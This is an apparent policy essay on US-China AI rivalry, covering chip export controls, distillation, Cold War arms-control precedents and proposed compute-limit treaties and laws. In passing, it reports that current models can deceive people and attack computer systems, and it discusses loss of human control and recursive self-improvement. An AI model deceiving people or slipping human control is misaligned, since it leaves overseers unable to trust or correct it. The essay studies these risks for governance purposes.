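Anthropic has tried to stop such copying by refusing customers. In September 2025 it barred organisations majority-owned by companies from China and other countries it considers adversarial, wherever they operate. One stated reason was that these organisations could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. An executive expected the ban to cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But the ban does little against someone who opens accounts under false names. A developer could prevent distillation completely only by keeping its model private, but it would then earn nothing from the model, and the public would know less about it.

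### How much the controls have slowed China

Chinese developers' complaints are the best evidence that the controls work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of the company's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Companies sometimes exaggerate a shortage to get help from their government, but a company that tells customers and investors a rival will stay ahead risks losing business and investment.

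Smuggling eases the shortage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The true number is very uncertain, but if the middle estimate is right, smugglers brought in more than 180 times as many chips as the number of H100s that a Chinese company may now rent from one data centre without a licence.

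Renting may have mattered even more than smuggling. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so the three gigawatts of capacity that Patel described in Malaysia could power about two million of them. The number available to Chinese companies there must be far lower, since much of the capacity went to other customers or ordinary computing. But even a tenth of the two million would exceed the middle estimate for smuggling. The November rule therefore probably closes a bigger gap than better customs checks would, if the Bureau enforces it.

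DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia designed to get around the 2022 rule and that China could legally buy until October 2023. V3 is therefore good evidence that the first rule had a loophole. People often cite DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls failed, but it is poor evidence about the later rules. Chips also last for years, so a developer that stocked up before a ban feels the effect only when it needs a larger or newer cluster.

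The Chinese laboratories' lag of several months doesn't show whether the controls have worked either, because nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them. The laboratories might have caught up, or the same talent and distillation might have kept them about where they are now. The controls have probably affected how much AI China can use more than how good its best model is.

### Buying time or feeding the rivalry

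The main argument for the controls is that, if the decisive years for AI are close, even a temporary shortage could leave China without enough chips when they matter most. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger lead also makes it safer for the leader to slow down alone. And Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on dangerous AI development.

The American government has used the controls in bargaining, but is not known to have obtained any limit on AI in return. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to any company at least half-owned by organisations on its lists. In October, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. After Trump met Xi in Busan, both sides suspended these measures for a year. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) records that the American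 suspension followed trade negotiations with China. Washington suspended its rule to protect its supply of metals. It also let Nvidia sell H20 and H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

Each new control has also given China a reason to build its own chip industry. China's state chip fund dates from 2014, so China wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. But Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and Huawei had trouble finding customers until the controls pushed those companies towards it. The American industry association SIA (2024) adds that overseas markets bring in more than 80 per cent of US chip sales and pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. The association represents the companies that lose the sales, and its argument is weaker while American spending on data centres gives Nvidia plenty of other buyers.

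Both sides of this argument can be right about different periods. A ban hurts China most in the first few years, when Huawei can't replace what Nvidia would have sold, and helps China most later, after Huawei has had years of guaranteed customers. Someone who expects decisive AI by 2028 should therefore favour strict controls, while someone who expects it in the 2040s has good reason to doubt them. Repeatedly reversing the policy is hard to defend on either view, because it lets chips through now while giving Chinese buyers reason to expect that American supply could stop at any time.

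The controls also give Beijing more reason to see any cap on computing power as the trap Sullivan described after the Geneva talks. To overcome that suspicion, Washington would probably have to accept a limit on its own laboratories too.

### A limit on one side

The November rule applies based on how much computing power a company uses and where it is headquartered, before anyone has built an application. Its only exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, which pick videos or products for a user. The Bureau considers these less dangerous, but a data centre may find it hard to tell whether a customer is using chips to rank videos or to train a language model.

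The export controls do not limit what American companies can build with the same chips. They may even speed those companies up, because factories can make only so many advanced chips, and those that don't go to China can go to American laboratories. One condition for selling H200s to China addresses this limited supply by protecting factory capacity that could produce equally or more advanced chips.

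American politicians describe the controls in the same terms. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). When the Commerce Department restored access to Fable 5, Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to strengthen American leadership in AI. So far the United States has used the controls mainly to stay ahead. A government that wanted both countries to slow down could use many of the same tools, such as limits on computing power and checks on who rents it, but it would have to apply them to its own companies as well.

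## Lessons from earlier arms control

Rival governments have sometimes signed treaties in which each side agreed to limit its own weapons if the other did the same. Some of these treaties capped a capability, such as the number of missiles a state could own, while others banned only a use or a purpose.

| Agreement | What it limited | Kind of limit | How states checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Capability | Spies and news reports |
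| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Chemical and biological attacks in war | Use | Evidence from the battlefield |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Capability, with civil use allowed | International inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Germs and toxins kept for hostile purposes | Purpose | No inspections |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | Capability | Satellites and other intelligence |
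| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Land-based missiles of medium range | Capability | Inspectors and intelligence |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START, 1991) | Long-range nuclear weapons | Capability | Inspectors and intelligence |

None of these treaties banned scientific research itself, which a limit on AI might have to do.

### Battleships, uranium, missiles and germs

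The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could own. It limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so the navies competed by building more of them. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, had to close that gap. Even so, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits the two treaties with holding down spending on large warships for over a decade.

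A cap on training compute could shift competition in the same way. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects that AI would keep improving under such a cap through better algorithms and training data.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. It allows the others to enrich uranium for power stations, but the same plants can enrich it for bombs, so those states must admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes an American official who said in 1967 that intelligence agencies could often find a nuclear facility but usually couldn't tell what went on inside. A large data centre poses the same problem, because a satellite can photograph the building but not what its chips are computing.

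The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. But the treaty did not stop the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both kept their weapons. A similar treaty on AI could keep other countries from building frontier models while American and Chinese laboratories continued to build them.

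The INF Treaty required the two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's sites. START then cut their long-range nuclear weapons. It had a term of 15 years, which the parties could extend by five, and either could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. START ran its full term, to December 2009, although the Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing it.

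The United States and Russia extended its successor, New START, for five years in 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026.

START let either country withdraw with six months' notice, which was a modest risk because each kept thousands of warheads. The best American and Chinese AI models are about six months apart, so a state that left an AI treaty could overtake its rival before the rival had rebuilt its own programme.

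The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, but a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use the same microbes and equipment. The convention set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

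The Geneva Protocol forbade chemical and biological attacks but let states make and store the weapons. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use them in battle, partly because each feared retaliation. The promise by Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear launches also restricts how weapons are used, and it could prevent a disaster without limiting what either country builds.

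### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspections that would catch a cheat may also show a rival where to attack. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason why arms control is rare. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and its rival can respond by arming or going to war. A deal spares both sides these costs. If one leaves out the model's discount on future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat as long as

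[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

- λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the value that the deal creates, which is also the most the rival can offer for compliance.
- G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one who gets caught.
- k is the cost of the secret programme.

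Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the rival needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the rival needs about a 63 per cent chance. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore require much closer monitoring. Spies were good enough for monitoring battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open, but an AI training run can finish in months inside a building.

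An arms control agreement must also be safe for the state being inspected. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would have revealed dangerously low stocks of some war material. Inspectors could have checked limits on armies and air forces, as they had in defeated Germany, but the great powers would not accept inspectors at home. They agreed only to limits on warships, which they could count without inspectors.

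The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around this problem in the INF talks. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not let Soviet inspectors into its most secret factories. Its later proposal put inspectors at only one missile factory, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones. This system might have missed some cheating, but both sides judged that it would catch enough.

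Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI laboratory that turned inspectors away might likewise be hiding a forbidden training run, or only protecting its algorithms.

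Coe and Vaynman probably give politics too little weight. By their own account, the Soviet position on the INF Treaty changed largely because political leaders decided that the armed forces were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. The proposed inspections had also become more limited, but accepting them still required leaders willing to discount the military's objections. In her later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. A deal on AI that looks too dangerous to one government might therefore be acceptable to the next.

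### Technologies with civil uses

Almost every military technology has some civil use, so having one doesn't by itself prevent an arms control agreement. Vaynman and Volpe rate 24 technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civil activity, based on a technology's appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. High integration makes inspection riskier, because an inspector who checks one thing will see many others.

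| | Few uses | Spread through the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civil uses look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Military and civil uses look alike | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Cyber weapons, modern drones, biotechnology, satellites since about 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table the "dead zone". Rivals there need intrusive inspections but can't safely allow them. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had no means of verification.

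A technology can move between these groups. In 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open pads, and the two countries agreed on limits that did not require inspectors. Satellites moved the other way. Early ones had few uses, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

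The two studies differ on why missile limits succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe think the silos mattered more. Both probably helped. The second explanation is more useful for AI because it means governments can make a technology easier to limit by changing where and how they use it.

### AI software and chip clusters

AI software is firmly in the dead zone. The same weights can be used to summarise medical records or plan an air strike, and switching between the two takes no new equipment. A company can copy the weights in seconds. Inspectors who examined a military model closely enough to learn its purpose might also learn how to defeat it or build a commercial rival.

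Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to controlling AI in general "insurmountable". But they left components and supporting technologies, such as microprocessors, out of their data, so their conclusion about AI is a prediction based on other cases.

Large clusters of AI chips are a better target. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its draft treaty on them because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain.

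In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that a data centre for advertising or weather forecasts differs "only in degree" from one that trains a language model, and that an outsider couldn't tell whether it was running a forecast or training a model with 70 billion parameters. But training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Treaties can also set limits on things that differ only in degree. The Washington Naval Treaty, for example, defined a battleship essentially as a warship above 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches.

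Koonin is right that a cluster's purpose is hard to see. It can switch from running a shopping assistant to training a military model without any change to the building. But inspectors wouldn't need to know the purpose if a treaty capped every large training run, civil or military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have avoided the need to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the powers would have had to give up lorries and cars. A cap on AI training would require a smaller sacrifice, since people could keep using existing models. Koonin still doubts that any government could sustain the cap once voters saw it as delaying better medicines and diagnoses.

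Inspecting a data centre would also expose more than inspecting a uranium plant, which reveals little about a country's army. A single cluster may hold a developer's algorithms, its customers' files and military work. Large clusters therefore lie between nuclear plants, where states have accepted inspectors, and the dead zone. Governments could bring them closer to the nuclear case by confining frontier training to separate sites, much as silos separated missiles from space rockets. Separate sites would not help with a trained model, which is only a file.

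For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on behaviour rather than capability, because states can observe the effects of an attack more easily than the development of a weapon. They accept that this means responding after the damage is done. A late response may be tolerable for a cyberattack on one company, but it would work poorly in a race for a decisive capability, since the first visible effect could come after the race is over.

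### Time and cheating

Anthropic has warned that arms control for AI may come too late. In a passage quoted in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), it says that regimes like the INF Treaty's "took decades to build" and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

The speed of arms control has varied widely. The Washington naval conference produced its treaty in under three months because nobody needed inspectors. Negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took about seven years, including a break, and much of the difficulty was over inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first atomic bomb.

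Dodge and Hochberg expect China and other authoritarian states to cheat, and more time would not prevent that. They point out that the victors of the First World War knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but did nothing effective about it. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge works, adds that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations.

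This reluctance is the sceptics' strongest point. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival that detects cheating responds at once, but real governments may argue about the evidence or decide that an imperfect treaty is better than none. By both British and French accounts, inspections in Germany worked while the victors kept them up, so the limits failed because the victors lost the will to enforce them. An AI treaty could fail for the same reason even if inspectors found every illegal chip.

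But Versailles was imposed on a defeated country, which had strong reason to escape its terms. The naval treaties, the INF Treaty and START were bargains between rivals who each gained something. Coe and Vaynman write that with enough monitoring, "there is no need for trust". The Soviet Union was a dictatorship when it destroyed its INF missiles while American inspectors watched, and in the same years it was secretly making biological weapons in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors.

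Even the INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States left it after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Democracies also leave treaties that no longer suit them, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences.

Dodge and Hochberg are probably right that China would join an AI treaty only to gain an advantage, but seeking an advantage is a normal reason to negotiate. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three aims of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued several of these aims at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A treaty can work when both sides want an advantage, as long as each expects to be better off with it.

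In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wants the kind of doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. Cold War arms control agreements are a reasonable precedent for limits on large chip clusters, but a weak one for limits on software. A treaty on clusters would need inspectors, so it would probably take longer to negotiate than the naval treaty did. Governments could shorten the negotiations by developing and testing ways to inspect data centres before they agree on what to limit.

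## Proposed treaties and laws to limit AI capabilities

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit on AI capabilities, but researchers, companies and members of Congress have proposed several. Some are treaties that would bind both countries from the start. Others are American laws or industry standards whose supporters hope other countries will eventually accept similar limits.

### A treaty against large training runs

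Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft treaty in November 2025. They think developers are not on course to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend (the alignment problem) before someone builds superintelligence. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, so their argument doesn't require certainty that it will happen.

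The treaty would set two limits on the compute used to train a model.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are very low. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for the treaty's ban. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would have banned training either one. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power would produce dangerous abilities, and they think setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

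The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40 per cent of its maximum, the 16 reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. The owner of a legal cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule within weeks, but would need years to complete a banned run. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks at the same speed per chip. The rule on clusters makes the ban on large runs enforceable, provided that nobody secretly links many small clusters.

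To apply this rule, governments would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of asking owners to register their chips voluntarily, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

Finally, the treaty would restrict research into more capable general AI, and research that could make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the first kind of research. Governments would interview them, gather intelligence and encourage whistleblowers. In permitted training runs, developers could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of banned research.

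Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would probably also face a First Amendment challenge. But without some limit on research, the limits on compute would gradually stop working.

### Why compute thresholds lose their grip

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how this rate, or a sixfold rate, would affect the treaty's limits.

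| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What a 10^24 FLOP run would match after two years | Time until a 10^22 FLOP run matches today's 10^24 run |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today | About 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | A run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today | About 2.6 years |

The last column is more worrying because, after about four years of threefold annual progress, a developer could train a model as good as today's 10^24 FLOP models on 16 chips in 18 days without needing approval. The treaty's members could lower the limits every year to prevent this, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

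Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Steady improvement would give governments time to adjust the limits, but a breakthrough like this might not.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by training it further (post-training), for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Someone could take a published model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train and improve it with a much smaller run, so a treaty has to count additional training of old models as well as the training of new ones. A limit on training doesn't cover inference compute, the computing power used to produce an answer, though a model can solve harder problems with more of it.

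Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone trained an AI that could do much of the work of developing AI. Once such an AI existed, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them, which would be more intrusive. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was becoming better able to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a treaty signed now would probably need rules on what laboratories may do with the models they already have.

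### The cost of a halt, and who would bear it

Amodei has a personal reason to worry about delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If more advanced AI led to cures that prevented one in ten of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year, a halt would result in 6 million more deaths for each year it lasted. But a halt that reduced the chance of human extinction by 10 percentage points would save, on average, 800 million people now living, which is more than the number who would die from 130 years of such delay. If it reduced the chance by only one point, it would save about as many people as would die from 13 years of delay.

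These numbers exclude future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for a halt. The numbers also show that the case depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk of extinction, as well as on how large that risk is. A halt that lasts decades and then collapses, or that merely moves development to a secret laboratory, might reduce the risk very little.

The United States would also give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. American laboratories have far more computing power than Chinese ones, but the treaty would bar both from large training runs. China's existing models would still be some months behind, though that gap would matter less as the models aged. A cap set at the American frontier would let American companies finish their best models first, so this treaty is a better offer for China but harder to get Washington to accept.

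### Two governments in charge

An executive council would govern the MIRI treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with significant influence over AI could join later. A small council could change the rules quickly, and each government could use its own intelligence to check the other. States that joined would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

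Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse its power to track chips and researchers. They reply that, without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That would concentrate power far more, but only if someone built a superintelligence that people could control, whereas governments would have the tracking powers as soon as the treaty took effect.

The reply also doesn't solve the problem for countries outside the council, such as India and Brazil, which would have to accept limits that the United States and China could change without them. China would find this hard to defend after calling for wider access to AI. Giving other countries votes would make the treaty fairer but slower to adapt, a serious drawback when algorithms improve quickly.

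The treaty has to deal with countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under their treaty, members would therefore first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, then impose sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

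Export controls would probably be enough against most countries, because very few can make advanced chips. Force would matter most against a large state with its own chips, which is also the most dangerous to attack. A nuclear-armed government whose data centre came under attack might retaliate even if it knew the attackers wanted only to stop a training run. Joint action by the United States and China would at least be less likely to start a war between the two than the threats of sabotage discussed earlier.

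### Licences in exchange for chips

Haydn Belfield, who studies AI governance, proposed four institutions in 2025 that would allow frontier training to continue under supervision. Governments would first require risk assessments and approval for large domestic training runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would then check each country's regulatory system. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The fourth institution, a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies, would carry out frontier training runs.

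This plan gives countries a better reason to join than MIRI's does, because they would get chips they could use for advanced AI. It also requires much less agreement on how dangerous AI is. A government that only wanted a reliable supply of chips might accept the inspections.

The plan's institutions would work well for preventing new countries from entering the race unsupervised, but they wouldn't necessarily slow down the United States and China, the two countries already in it. The United States already restricts the best chips for China, and China is building its own chip industry, so the offer would attract China only if the United States relaxed those controls. China would also have good reason to see a joint project between the United States and its allies as a larger competitor.

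### Chips that can run models but not train them

Another proposal, from October 2026, is to make only chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones. This would make a limit less disruptive, since hospitals and companies could keep using AI while the existing chips that can train more capable systems gradually wore out.

The idea of making chips that can run AI models but not train them relies on a physical difference between the two tasks. To run a model, a chip reads the model's weights and leaves them unchanged. In training, chips repeatedly work out how to adjust the weights, write the new values to memory and share the results with thousands of other chips. A designer could make training impossible by building a model's weights permanently into the chip, but the chip could then run only that model. A less drastic option is to leave out the fast links between chips.

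Slow links between chips would probably not be enough on their own, since DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have slower links. Chips designed only to run models could also produce the trial answers used in post-training, so developers would need training chips only to adjust the weights afterward.

A country that had stockpiled chips before the rule took effect would have an advantage, so governments would still need to find and monitor existing chips. Chinese factories would also have to follow the rule. Otherwise, it would end the American lead in training chips while China continued to make its own.

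### When a limit should end

A government will be more willing to accept a limit if it knows how the limit can end. MIRI's treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it, including years of success in alignment research, established agreement that the methods work, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They allow for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments could always end it sooner.

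Some people at AI companies hope that AI systems could do the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this because a weak system may not be able to solve the problem, and a system strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous.

In a paper published in July 2026, Finke surveys arms control and environmental treaties for precedents. None of them defines when its purpose would be complete, and they mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. A treaty limiting AI probably needs more than this, because a permanent limit would give up large benefits if researchers made the technology safe.

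Finke judges possible conditions by four standards, here in order of importance:

- Accuracy: the condition reflects how dangerous AI development really is.
- Sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about AI has a realistic way out.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has come true.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

A fixed end date does well on the last two standards but has no connection to the danger. Companies could also use the time before the limit expires to prepare for a burst of development. A council of experts could assess the danger better. But one government might care most about unemployment and another about extinction, and either might refuse to let the council decide.

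A treaty with no end date or withdrawal clause would be very hard to leave. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows withdrawal from such a treaty only if all the parties agree or circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks the second exception might apply if a country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

Finke recommends combining these ideas. The limit would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation established at the start would then specify the conditions for safe development. Governments could raise the compute limit in steps instead of removing it all at once. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke assumes that no member could switch off another's data centres, so the main penalty for breaking the treaty would be a damaged reputation, and a government with no legal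 way to leave might cheat.

The four months come from a scenario in which an outsider has enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre to hold them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. But this reasoning assumes a limit near the scale of today's frontier training runs. MIRI's limit is so much lower that an outsider could pass it with a few thousand chips in an existing building, so four months could be too long to wait.

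A shorter notice period would give the remaining members less time to react if the United States or China left, so no single period suits both cases. Governments could instead let members raise the limit together in an emergency, so that an outside threat didn't force any of them to leave.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei has moved in stages from asking for tests to asking for a slower pace of AI development. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow to act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the essay, published in June, called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

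In September Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", a phrase also used in the open letter of July 2026. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers could now use the extra time from a slowdown to study these dangers.

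Amodei's plan in September had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate their companies' pace, and the United States would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second would need help from the American government, because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei wanted an exemption for such talks. He also raised the idea of an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and thought was barely possible.

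The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time to pass. By 30 November he was proposing a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five parts, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as at release.
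- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and regulators could block a training run, internal use or a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

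The law would cover development and internal deployment directly, whereas the EU AI Act depends on whether a company has placed a model on the market. It would also let a regulator block a training run, which California's SB 53 does not allow.

The waiting period between model generations is the most unusual part. Amodei distinguishes between using AI to help human researchers, which companies already do, and full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people. The wait would give people time to examine each model before it helped build the next. Even if training were instant, a 90-day wait would limit development to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six.

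Anthropic's own rule is much weaker. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time. Waiting 14 days would allow up to 26 generations a year. Training takes much longer than 14 days, so the rule will have little effect unless AI speeds up development enormously.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks even the longer waits are too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Four generations a year could still mean very fast progress if each were much better than the last. A company could also avoid the wait by making each model only slightly more capable, or by describing its work as safety research, since methods that make a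 model follow instructions better often make it more useful too. The waiting period would prevent the most extreme acceleration, but it wouldn't by itself hold AI development to its present speed.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute. A rule covering any model that could design a dangerous virus, for example, would still apply if better algorithms let a company train one with less compute. But a regulator can count chips before a training run begins, whereas it usually learns what a model can do only afterwards. Scher and colleagues want compute limits because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Regulators could combine the two approaches by requiring permission for runs above a compute limit and using capability tests to decide whether those runs could continue.

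### OpenAI's limit relative to people

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI believes that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too intelligent. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of the future.

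OpenAI wants to set thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. More capable models generally have lower perplexity, so developers could not go below a threshold without showing that they had adequate safeguards. The company's first test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

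Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it reflects improvements in algorithms and data. Developers can also measure it during training and forecast it fairly well from smaller runs, so a regulator might be able to act before a model is finished. This would partly solve the timing problem with capability tests.

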